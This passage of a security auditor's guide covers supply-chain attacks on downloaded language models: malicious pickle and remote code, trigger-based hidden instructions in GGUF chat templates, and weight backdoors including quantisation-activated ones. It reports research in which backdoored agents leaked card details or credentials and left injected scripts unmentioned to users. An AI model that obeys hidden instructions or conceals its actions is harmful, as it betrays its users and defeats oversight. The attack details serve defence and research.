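PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find out which functions its genuine models need, then allows only those functions when somebody loads a model made with that library. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, adding less than 3% to the loading time.

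That means it refused 51 harmless models. Qin and colleagues note that 36 of these were YOLO models, a popular family for recognising objects in images, so the system works much better for some libraries than for others. Kellas and colleagues also accept that an attacker might find a way to do harm using only permitted functions, though this would be much harder. If a safetensors version of the same model exists, it is the simpler option for an auditor.

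### Code in neighbouring files

Choosing safetensors doesn't protect the user from harmful code in another file of the same repository. Some models have an unusual design that the standard libraries don't support, so their publishers supply Python files that define it. A settings file, `config.json`, specifies which Python files to use. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs them only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option, which means agreeing to run a stranger's program.

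The campaign that JFrog investigated in November 2026 used this method. According to ThreatRoundup, the settings file of the fake Llama 3.2 model pointed to Python files that stole passwords and keys, and they ran before the library had read any weights. The attacker also put the same code in two pickle files and wrote a chat template that tried to run code. Such templates are a separate danger in some runtimes (CVE-2026-5760 is one example). Up-to-date software with default settings would have blocked the code in the pickle files and the template, but it would have run the Python files once the user gave permission.

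The program uploaded whatever it stole to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Many organisations allow their servers to connect to Hugging Face, so this traffic might have looked normal. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from the site but not upload to it.

The attacker's later model, which drew no warning from the hub, contained settings and code but no weights, so an inventory that listed only weights files would also have missed it. For any model in the Transformers format, an auditor should therefore record the hashes of the settings file and any Python files as well as the weights, and note whether the program that loads the model has `trust_remote_code` turned on.

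Leaving the option off is sensible, but it was not enough in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, which has about seven million downloads a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zafran found several ways for a repository to run its own code without the user's permission. The flaws are listed as CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513.

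All of them were possible because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. In one case, the two steps looked for different file names. In another, the library fetched the settings twice, once for the check and once for use, and an attacker could change them in between. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds and existed only on a first download. But Zafran noted that the owner of a popular repository could briefly publish harmful settings and then restore the old ones, and some users would probably be affected.

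Pinning a commit should prevent this last attack, because both requests would then fetch the same settings. It would not help against a repository that was malicious from the start. Version 0.38.0, which Hugging Face released on 1 May 2026, moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. By the time Zafran's findings became news in late July, anyone who updates regularly already had the fix. Hugging Face has also acknowledged a similar flaw that Zafran found in Transformers.

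### What Hugging Face's scanners look for

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes several scans run on uploaded files. ClamAV and VirusTotal look for known malware of any kind. Another scanner lists the functions that a pickle file would import. Tools from Protect AI and JFrog look for features that attackers have used in various model formats.

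These scanners examine a file without running it and mostly rely on rules about what is suspicious, so they can miss an attack that nobody has written a rule for. In early 2025, a researcher disclosed a way to run code through a `.keras` file, a format that people considered safe. Protect AI's scanner soon had a rule for it, but weeks later other scanners on the site still did not flag such files.

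Qin and colleagues measured how the hub's results look in practice. Among the popular repositories in their study, 8,859 pickle files had a result:

- 5,840 had the label "safe"
- 2,998 had "caution"
- 21 had "unsafe"

Another 685 pickle files, about 7% of the total, had no valid result. A user who sees no warning on such a file might assume it passed.

A third of the scanned files had a caution label, which is too many for the label to be much use. The flair model for finding names had a similar warning. Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless, and hardly any users would do that.

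Qin and colleagues measured false alarms by running three scanners on 706 harmless files, made up of 685 without a result and 21 that the hub had labelled "unsafe". PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses for pickle, wrongly flagged 177 of them (25.1%). This slightly overstates its false alarm rate, because the 21 were included only because a scanner had flagged them. Without them, the rate is 22.8%. Fickling flagged nearly all the files. Protect AI's ModelScan raised few false alarms but could not process about 30% of the files.

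The scanners also missed malicious files. None of the three could scan one group of malicious test files, and ModelScan marked as safe every file it could scan in another group. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Because a determined attacker can evade a scanner, a clean result is weak evidence that a file from an unknown publisher is safe.

Newer methods do better in tests. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows a pickle file's instructions step by step without carrying out the dangerous ones, then checks how the file uses each function instead of relying on the function's name alone. It caught all 92 malicious models in a test collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones.

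That difference would matter a great deal on a real hub, where nearly all files are harmless. Across the 9,544 pickle files in the study, a false-alarm rate of 25% would produce about 2,400 mistaken warnings, while a rate of 0.7% would produce about 67, few enough for a person to investigate. However, Qin and colleagues assembled the test collection themselves and included attacks they had discovered, so DITTO may do less well against methods its makers have not seen.

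Digregorio and colleagues instead built a system that runs the model and monitors what it does to the computer. Models normally have little need to start other programs or open network connections, so unexpected actions stand out whatever the file format. The system made no errors on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and a smaller set of known attacks. It detects only harm to the computer, so it would miss a model designed to give bad answers. It also has to run a possibly malicious file, which is safe only on an isolated machine.

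An auditor should expect even less from the hub's warnings for GGUF files, since much of the scanning concerns pickle. All five malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 were still online at the time of the scan. But scanners' rules improve, so a file that had no warning when it was downloaded may have one a few weeks later, and it is worth checking the result again.

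## The chat template inside the file

A GGUF file normally contains only one program, its chat template. Most developers write templates in Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops. The template runs each time the user sends a message and determines the exact text the model receives. Hub scanners mostly look for code that could attack the computer.

### From two messages to the model's input

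A language model can only continue a piece of text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that even a conversation reaches the model as one long sequence of tokens, with special markers, which the chat template adds, to show where each message begins and who sent it.

Suppose a program sends the model two messages. One is an instruction from the program's maker, "Answer in one sentence", and the other is the user's question, "What is a haiku?" A typical template would:

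1. write a marker that opens a system turn (the place for instructions from whoever set up the model), copy in the instruction, and write a marker that closes the turn
2. write a marker that opens a user's turn, copy in the question, and close that turn
3. write a marker that opens the assistant's turn and stop there

The model then continues from the last marker, and its continuation is the reply. Without that marker, it might add to the user's question instead of answering it.

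Models need different markers because their developers trained them on different formats. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral's format encloses the user's messages in a pair of tags, while Zephyr's labels each speaker. The wrong template can make a model perform much worse, as Patodiya's tests of DeepSeek Coder showed. Developers therefore supply a template with the model, and runtimes normally apply it automatically.

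A GGUF file can have more than one template. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's survey for the data-analysis company Splunk, found extra entries for models that use tools, and one that supplied the opening of the model's reply. All their keys begin with `tokenizer.chat_template`, so an auditor should search for that prefix. Ollama packages need a separate check. According to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a typical one has templates in another language, Go, outside the GGUF file.

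### Templates that run code

Jinja2 is a Python tool, and its templates can call ordinary Python functions unless the runtime uses a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks such calls. In 2024 the researcher Patrick Peng disclosed that llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python programs, had no sandbox for templates, so a malicious template could run any code on the machine. Version 0.2.72 fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-34359.

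Two years later the same mistake turned up in SGLang, a program companies use to serve models to many people at once. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, described it in April 2026 as CVE-2026-5760. SGLang's reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance to a query, had no sandbox. Once someone loaded a malicious GGUF file, a request to that function would run the attacker's code on the server. The risk was highest for servers that accepted requests from outside networks.

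SGLang's maintainers did not reply to CERT/CC, whose note still listed no patch when it was last updated on 27 April. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* records that the project accepted a fix two days later and that version 0.5.11 includes it. An auditor who read only the CERT/CC note would wrongly conclude that no safe version was available.

Updating the runtime removes both flaws, but it is no help if the template does its harm through the text it writes.

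### Instructions the user never sees

A sandbox stops a template from reaching the operating system but still lets it write text for the model, which is its purpose. Suppose someone changes the template in the earlier example so that, whenever the user's message contains "haiku", it adds another system turn telling the model to recommend Acme notebooks. The user sees only their own message and a reply that includes the recommendation. The runtime has worked correctly, so it has no bug to fix.

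The security company Pillar Security disclosed this danger in July 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes an altered version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini that told jokes and answered general questions normally. When someone asked it for a web page, the template made it add a malicious script.

Fogel and colleagues later defined the attack more exactly:

- if the user's latest message contains the trigger, the model reads the hidden instruction followed by the normal input
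- otherwise, the model reads the normal input

The hidden instruction comes before any instruction from the program's maker. It adds fewer than ten lines, while an ordinary template may have hundreds.

The attacker in this scenario needs very little access. They download a legitimate GGUF file, replace its template and upload the result to a hub. They don't change the weights or training data, or break into anyone's computer. The victim is a developer or organisation that assumes the template is the original one. The attacker picks a trigger that the intended victims are likely to type anyway, so they set off the attack themselves.

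### How often models obeyed

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with between one billion and 72 billion weights. They ran each model with its original template and with an altered one, each with and without the trigger phrase. These four conditions let them separate the effect of the attack from any effect of the trigger phrase alone.

In the first experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each condition. With the altered template and the trigger together, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States.

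In the other conditions, accuracy differed from the baseline by 1.7 percentage points on average. A small difference is expected because, by definition, an altered template produces exactly the same text as the original when the trigger is absent. Testing a model with ordinary questions is therefore a poor way to find this kind of backdoor.

Larger models tended to follow the hidden instruction more closely. With the trigger, accuracy was 19.2% for the Llama model with one billion weights and 0.2% for the one with 70 billion. The main exception was Qwen3-4B, which still answered 67.6% of questions correctly.

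A second experiment used the trigger "include references if relevant" to make models insert a link of the researchers' choice. On average, the models inserted it in about 90% of cases when the link was visible, 81% when they were told to hide it in a comment in the page's code, and 67% when it had to be encoded. No model produced the link in any of the other conditions.

The choice of runtime made little difference. Fogel and colleagues repeated the accuracy test on three of the models, running each in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. In all 12 combinations of model and runtime, accuracy with the trigger present was between 2.0% and 9.8%.

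The models were following a system instruction, as their developers had trained them to do, so these results don't reveal a defect in them. Anyone could make a model give wrong answers by typing the same instruction. The danger is that a stranger can insert the instruction through a downloaded file without the user's knowledge.

### Agents with tools

A hidden instruction can lead an agent to take actions as well as mislead its user. Fogel and colleagues demonstrated this with two popular open-source agents. In one test, a web-browsing agent shopped at a mock store. The trigger was text that appears on any checkout page, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the test card's details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that didn't reach the checkout.

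The other test used OpenHands, an agent that writes software. When the developer asked it to make a web application "production ready", it did the work and also added a link to a script controlled by the researchers. It didn't mention the script when it explained its changes. Anyone who later visited the application would have run the script, so the attack could harm people who had never used the model.

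The team then ran a broader test of 3,868 episodes using two standard sets of tasks. AgentDojo covers work such as banking and travel booking. Agent Security Bench gives agents in ten different roles legitimate tools and one supplied by an attacker. The table shows how often each model did what the attacker wanted.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger |
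|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 83.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 33.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 15.8% | 7.0% |

On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%. It was higher on the other benchmark, but it was similar there with the original template, so the altered template was not the cause. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, chose the attacker's tool 17.2% of the time with its original template, perhaps because the tool's description made it look useful.

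Qwen3-8B looks safer than the other two, but mostly because of how it works through a task, since it rarely refused. In about 46% of the failed AgentDojo attacks against it, it reasoned only about the user's request and overlooked the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it reached its length limit before acting, and in 15% it tried to follow the hidden instruction but got an account number wrong. Attacks with simpler instructions would probably succeed more often.

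Fogel and colleagues also measured how well the agents did their normal tasks without the trigger. On AgentDojo, all three agents completed slightly fewer tasks with the altered template than with the original, by 3.3, 3.3 and 7.4 percentage points, which the team considers negligible. Without the trigger, the model reads the same text with either template, so the drops are most likely due to chance differences between runs, but agent tests appear too noisy to rule out an effect.

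The benchmarks' own defences gave little protection. Most of them help the model distinguish its instructions from outside text, such as an email or a web page, but the template puts the hidden instruction where trusted instructions go. One defence cut Mistral-8B's rate on Agent Security Bench from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, where none of the automatic scans flagged them. They published a screenshot of one completed scan as evidence and removed the models.

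### What the hub's page shows

An auditor has to read the chat template in the downloaded file, because the model's Hugging Face page may not show it. Fogel found that the page showed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. Another file there, such as the popular four-bit version, could have a different template.

Pillar Security reported this to Hugging Face in June 2025. Hugging Face replied a week later that it was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the point in future designs. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. That position is less reasonable because LM Studio's search page didn't show templates at the time, so users couldn't easily see what they were choosing.

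Pillar sells a product that detects altered templates, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. For more than a year, there was also no public evidence that criminals had used the method on a hub.

### Four surveys of public templates

Several people have searched public GGUF files for malicious templates. The earliest search, Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024), came after the flaw in llama-cpp-python and looked for templates that could run code. Hodgkinson's survey in January 2026 looked for hidden instructions. *c4nary*, a free tool that analyses templates' structure without running them, later checked one file from nearly every GGUF repository on Hugging Face. Düzgün's scan in November 2026 was the largest.

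| Survey | Models or repositories covered | Templates examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, May 2024 | Over 116,000 GGUF models | About 46,000 | One, a researcher's own demonstration |
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | 156,838 GGUF models | About 50, after removing duplicates and routine entries | None malicious |
| *c4nary*, 2026 | 192,032 GGUF repositories | 137,698 | 28 dangerous, apparently all tests or research |
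| Düzgün, 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories of every kind | 572,184 | Five malicious models |

The template counts differ so much partly because the surveys counted different things. Most converters keep the developer's template, so thousands of repositories can share one. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) put the number of distinct templates at around 2,600 in January 2026, and Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 in April. The *c4nary* figure includes every repeat. Düzgün's total is more than twice the number of GGUF repositories on the site, so it presumably includes templates from other formats, several files from the same repository, or both.

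Hodgkinson's figure of 50 is harder to explain, because Fogel found about 50 times as many distinct templates in the same month. Hodgkinson first reduced the data to about 1,200 distinct records, then to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting. The article doesn't explain the second step in detail. If that step grouped broadly similar templates, it could have hidden a small malicious change, so the result is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

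The survey may also have missed most of the files. Hodgkinson counted about 219,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face, but Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million three months later. The site can't have grown that fast, so the two must have counted differently. *c4nary* also left files out. It examined only one per repository, so it would have missed an altered template in any of the others.

Of the 28 templates that *c4nary* flagged as dangerous, 24 would run code in a runtime without a sandbox, and four added hidden instructions. *Canary*, an earlier summary of the same project, called its 24 findings malicious, but *c4nary* describes the flagged repositories as apparent tests and research, which fits names such as "test-qwen2.5-7B". The templates aren't evidence of an attack, but they could still harm someone who loaded one by mistake.

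Düzgün's scan avoided some of these problems but was a snapshot of one day. It couldn't cover private repositories, models that had already disappeared, or other hubs such as the Ollama library. One of the two accounts it exposed had changed its templates only that day, so the same scan a day earlier would have found them harmless.

The November result is consistent with the earlier ones. Faisal reports that the five models were uploaded between 21 and 24 November, so no earlier survey could have found them. Malicious templates seem to be rare, but a January survey that found none doesn't show that a file uploaded in November is safe.

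### The models aimed at coding agents

Three of the five malicious models came from the account timdedid. All three were the same file, a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, although one repository's name advertised Qwen3.8. The account marketed them to people who work in computer security, who might have a good reason to want a model without safeguards.

The trigger was the phrase "What is", so the question about haiku would have set it off. The template then inserted a fake system instruction for AI agents that can use PowerShell, the Windows command line. The instruction was to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

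The attack could succeed only if the model followed the hidden instructions and the agent had permission to run commands. Someone who only chatted with the model in LM Studio was not at risk from this template. Even with an agent, the attack might well have failed, because the larger Qwen3 models in Fogel and colleagues' experiments often did not carry out hidden instructions, and a model with only 1.7 billion weights may be worse at using tools.

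The choice of trigger was also careless. The attack would reach many victims because the phrase was so common, but a user who asked a simple question and saw the model try to open PowerShell might well have become suspicious. The triggers in the experiments were rarer and would have been harder to discover by accident.

The remaining two models, from the account Mir2k, didn't need an agent, because they relied on the user to run the command that started the trojan.

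### Why downloads are not victims

Düzgün's headline mentions more than 2,400 victims, but the article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Of the 2,428 downloads, 1,946 were of the Mir2k models and 482 were of the timdedid models, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

Most people who downloaded a file could be harmed only if they then ran a command or gave an agent permission to run one. Faisal reports that an independent check on 28 November put the total at 2,807 downloads. Some of the 379 extra downloads may have come from security researchers who had read about the discovery the day before.

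Düzgün treats the number of downloads as an upper limit on affected users. That limit covers only people who got the files directly from Hugging Face, not those who received a copy from a colleague or from the Ollama library. KIberblick concludes that nobody knows how many computers were infected.

### Comparing a template with the developer's

The most direct defence is to extract the template from the GGUF file and compare it with the one in the developer's own repository. Fogel and colleagues published a small program that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and, if they differ, lists every changed line. A hidden instruction of the kind they tested would stand out as an unexpected block of text. If the model is already running in llama.cpp's server, the auditor can get the template from there, according to a change note for the server.

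The drawback is that many differences are legitimate. Hodgkinson found that mismatches between a file's template and the one on its repository page generally involved style, structure or adjustments for a particular runtime. Organisations also add their own instructions, and some may do so for safety. Fogel and colleagues found that a stricter template and system instruction together raised the rate at which models refused harmful requests by about 12 percentage points on average.

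For this reason, they consider a simple comparison impractical for a whole hub, where it would raise too many false alarms. An organisation with a few dozen model files is in a much easier position, because someone can read each difference. They should look for:

- conditions that test the words in a message (ordinary conditions mostly test who sent it or whether tools are available)
- sentences addressed to the model that come from neither the user nor the program
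- web addresses, commands, or requests to keep something from the user
- invisible characters

Any of these may have an innocent explanation, but a condition that checks the user's words followed by a new instruction to the model is much more suspicious than either alone.

*ggufdoctor*, another free tool, compares the templates' output instead of their code. It runs a file's template on a fixed set of conversations and checks whether the resulting text matches what the source model's template would produce. This ignores code differences that don't change the output, which should reduce false alarms. But it can expose a hidden instruction only if one of the conversations contains the trigger, so it is better at finding broken templates than malicious ones.

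All these comparisons work only if the developer's template is sound and the auditor knows who the developer is. For an "uncensored" model with no official version, the best reference is usually the template of the original model it came from.

### Supplying a reviewed template

An organisation can also ignore the template in the file and give the runtime one that somebody has already checked. llama.cpp's *function-calling.md* describes the `--chat-template-file` setting, which replaces the embedded template, and ThreatRoundup recommends it as protection against files like those of Mir2k and timdedid. This works even if nobody has noticed anything wrong with the embedded template, and it continues to work if the publisher changes that template in a later version of the file.

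A user can easily think a replacement template is in use when it isn't. In the support thread *Why is there no effect after changing chat template file?*, a vLLM user edited the template in the saved model's folder and found that nothing changed. They had to name the new template when starting the program. An auditor should therefore check how the runtime was started, not just whether there is a safe template on the disk.

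The replacement must also suit the model. A template written for a different model can make the answers much worse or stop the model from using tools, and people may then switch back to the embedded one. Replacing the template is worthwhile for a model that an organisation uses every day, but reading the embedded one is probably more realistic for someone who tries a new model each week.

### Pattern scanning

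Hubs could scan for suspicious templates automatically. Fogel and colleagues suggest flagging any template that goes through the messages, tests the user's words for a particular phrase and then adds a system instruction. They believe this rule would have caught their own altered files, but this is a weak test of it because they knew how those files worked.

*c4nary* provides better evidence that such scanning can be precise. It reports its own review of all 28 repositories with serious findings, which identified no false alarms. The tool also issues milder warnings, which at first affected 35% of templates but only 0.29% after adjustments. Across 137,698 templates, that would be about 400 warnings, few enough for people to read.

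A low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many malicious templates a scanner misses. According to *c4nary*'s documentation, an attacker can phrase a hidden instruction in a way its rules don't recognise. Scanning can help people choose which templates to read first, but a template that passes still needs a trustworthy source.

### Signed templates

Fogel argues that developers should sign their templates so that users can check them automatically. A signature on the template could survive quantisation, unlike one on the weights, because a converter can copy the template into the new file unchanged. A single signature could therefore cover every quantised version of a model.

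A signature would still no longer match the template if a converter fixed a mistake in it or adapted it to a particular runtime. The converter would have to sign the new version, and users would have to decide whether to trust that converter.

An organisation can get much of the benefit now by keeping its own list of approved templates, identified by hash. About 180,000 repositories contained 3,130 distinct templates, an average of nearly 60 repositories per template. Once somebody has reviewed a template, the organisation can accept the same text in any other file for the same model. Somebody needs to review any template with a new hash.

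## Hidden behaviour in the weights

An organisation can approve a chat template because somebody can read it, but nobody can read the weights in the same way. A GGUF file may have the right length, a reviewed template, a valid signature and tensors that match a repeated conversion, yet the model may still leak a password whenever a particular customer's name comes up. Format checks miss this because they deal with how a program reads the numbers. The harm comes from what the model computes with them, and no single number is wrong on its own.

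### What a backdoor is

A backdoor in the weights has the same effect as a malicious chat template. The model behaves normally until a condition called the trigger is met, then does what the attacker chose, but the rule for this isn't written out anywhere.

The trigger can be anything the model recognises in its input, such as a phrase, a date, a topic or a server name in a tool's output. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions research in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, and other research in which it was further training of the model.

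The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" trained in 2024 by a team led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that such models behaved helpfully during evaluation but could turn harmful when, for instance, the system prompt gave a particular year. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors. Since 2024, researchers have mostly studied how easily an attacker can create a backdoor and how someone who downloads the model could find it.

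### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose the trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 prompts, and a tester tries the model on 1,000 typical prompts. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.99

The test therefore misses the backdoor 99 times out of 100. To have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, the tester would need about 300,000 prompts, and would also have to notice that the answer was wrong. A company whose staff send the model 50,000 prompts a day would trigger it every other day on average.

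Backdoors often respond to more inputs than the attacker intended, which helps the tester a little. Microsoft found that part of a trigger phrase can be enough to activate one. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor meant to respond to phrases about Joe Biden that also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. But variations on a rare phrase are usually rare too, and a tester would have no reason to try a future date.

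In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion weights, to work normally as software agents until the system date reached 2026. From then on, on at least 99.6% of requests, the agents did what the user asked and also uploaded the user's credentials. In the main test, their replies never mentioned the upload. The original model, shown the same upload in its history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

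Standard benchmarks did little to reveal the backdoors. Across 18 of them, the altered versions of the larger model scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original on average. The smaller ones scored about six points lower, but a user might well attribute that to ordinary fine-tuning. Four safety and accuracy benchmarks also failed to distinguish the backdoored models from harmless ones trained on the same conversations.

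Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful about one of those four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some backdoors in their experiments shifted the score by up to 10%. The two teams may disagree because they planted different kinds of backdoor. In any case, Hughes and colleagues measured the shift against a clean model with otherwise identical training, which someone who downloads a file from a stranger won't have.

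### How little access an attacker needs

A model's training text comes largely from the public web. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much of that text an attacker would have to control to poison a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text.

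Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included 100. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. It worked even on the largest models, which were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

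This result is limited because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team measured it before the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The study therefore shows that an attacker can use 250 web pages to put a simple backdoor into a raw model, but not that the same number could make a finished chatbot steal passwords.

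More complicated behaviour seems to take more examples. In 161 training runs with the smaller Qwen3 model, Pallakonda and colleagues never got the credential theft to work reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, and it became common only from about 1,000. As in the earlier study, adding clean data did not prevent it. A thousand examples would be a lot to slip into somebody else's fine-tuning data, but a person who trains and publishes their own model can easily include that many.

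An attacker can also skip the training data and edit the weights directly. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons, small units within a layer, that had almost no effect on a model's normal output. They reprogrammed a few to produce a command when a trigger appeared. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, they changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons. The edited model predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of the tested sessions without it.

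The edit was less reliable in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where its success rate ranged from 51.0% to 83.7% depending on how much data the team used to adjust it. The edited Qwen models completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference few users would notice. The edit's success rates come from recorded sessions, so they don't show how often an agent working freely would carry out the whole attack.

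The researchers, who work for Microsoft, credit an AI agent, Claude Code, with discovering the core idea in February 2026. Such attacks may therefore soon require less expertise than the mathematics seems to require.

Pallakonda and colleagues point out that people who convert a model have the same opportunity to add a backdoor as its original publisher, and that a backdoor added during conversion would reach the most people. Repeating the conversion can expose such an edit.

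### A backdoor that quantisation switches on

Even a conversion that nobody has tampered with can make a well-behaved model misbehave, because its weights can round to the same stored values as those of a model that misbehaves. Suppose a program rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, and a tiny model misbehaves whenever its three weights add up to more than 0.15. Weights of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.02 add up to 0.14, so the original model behaves well, but they round to 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.2, so the converted model misbehaves.

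| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Total | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious original | 0.31 | 0.12 | −0.19 | 0.24 | Harmful |
| Disguised original | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.24 | 0.08 | Harmless |
| Either one after rounding | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Harmful |

An attacker can publish the disguised version and let anybody test it, because it is harmless at full precision. When someone honest then converts it by rounding the weights, which is a routine step, the result is the harmful model. If an auditor repeats the conversion, every tensor will match the converted file, even though that model is harmful.

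Egashira and colleagues showed that this attack works with GGUF. It is harder than the example suggests because the common GGUF recipes set the scale for each group of weights based on the whole group. An attacker therefore can't calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing the stored result, but the team found that an estimate was good enough.

The experiments tested the attack on three models (two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.1 8B) and nine quantisation types, in three scenarios. For each scenario, the table gives the results for one disguised version of Llama 3.1 8B, built to misbehave under all nine types.

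| Behaviour | Full precision | Q4_K_M | Largest increase among the nine types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a detectable security flaw | 0.0% | 63.9% | 88.7 percentage points |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.9% | 77.1% | 85.0 percentage points |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 1.6% | 23.4% | 30.1 percentage points |

The code scenario is the most worrying because someone choosing a model by its published results would have had good reason to prefer the disguised one. At full precision, the disguised model wrote code without a detectable flaw 100% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the clean original, and its general knowledge score was almost unchanged.

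Quantisation is the trigger in this attack, so the quantised file shows the harmful behaviour in response to ordinary prompts. A tester who uses that file can find it much more easily than behaviour triggered by a rare phrase. Anyone who asked the Q4_K_M copy 20 questions would notice the references to McDonald's. The insecure code would be easier to overlook, but a program that scans code for flaws could find it.

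An auditor has to test the file that people run, because tests of the full-precision model or a different quantised version can't rule out this attack. In the McDonald's scenario, the rate was 23.9% with one three-bit type and 85.9% with one five-bit type.

Hidden behaviour may also depend on the hardware that runs the model. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company CertiK, in which tiny differences in how hardware handles decimal numbers determined whether an agent called a tool. The safest test uses the same file, runtime and type of processor that the model's users will use.

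Converters could defend against the quantisation attack by adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising them. Egashira and colleagues found that this restored the security of the code the models generated, but the right amount of noise for the larger Qwen model was ten times what Llama needed, and that much noise began to reduce Llama's quality.

The attacker must also control the original weights, so a stranger's fine-tuned model is more likely to carry the attack than an official release from Meta or Alibaba.

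### Methods for finding backdoors

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes some of the first detectors, which were simple probes that read a sleeper agent's internal activity while it runs. They scored above 99% at distinguishing a sleeper agent about to misbehave from one behaving normally, where guessing would score 50%. But such a probe catches the misbehaviour only once the trigger has appeared, and it may not work on a different model. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms from comparing a model's answers with a safe baseline, but the test used only one implementation of a backdoored model.

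Newer methods try to find a backdoor before anyone relies on the model. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, needs only the weights and a way to run them. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then looks for fragments that act like a trigger, dominating the model's attention and making its output unusually predictable.

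Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that needs only the weights. It looks for last-layer neurons with unusual sizes or directions.

Other methods compare the suspect model with related clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly fine-tuning changed a model's response to each token, then subtracts the change that is normal for clean versions of the same base model. The token that stands out most is often part of the trigger. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) uses a script to summarise the changed weights on one page. A language model then compares the page with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

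Pallakonda and colleagues check each command an agent tries to run, rather than the model's weights. A small, fast program screens every command, and a language model reviews the most suspicious ones in the context of the conversation.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the tests covered | Backdoors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Sleeper agents | 36 of 41 | None |
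| Zeng and colleagues' detector | The weights | The team's own edits to three models | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| Khilar's ranking | The weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Trigger phrases in two models with about 360 million weights | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Bulut's summary | The weights, the base model, clean fine-tuned versions and a description of the intended change | Redirected web requests in a model with 270 million weights | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
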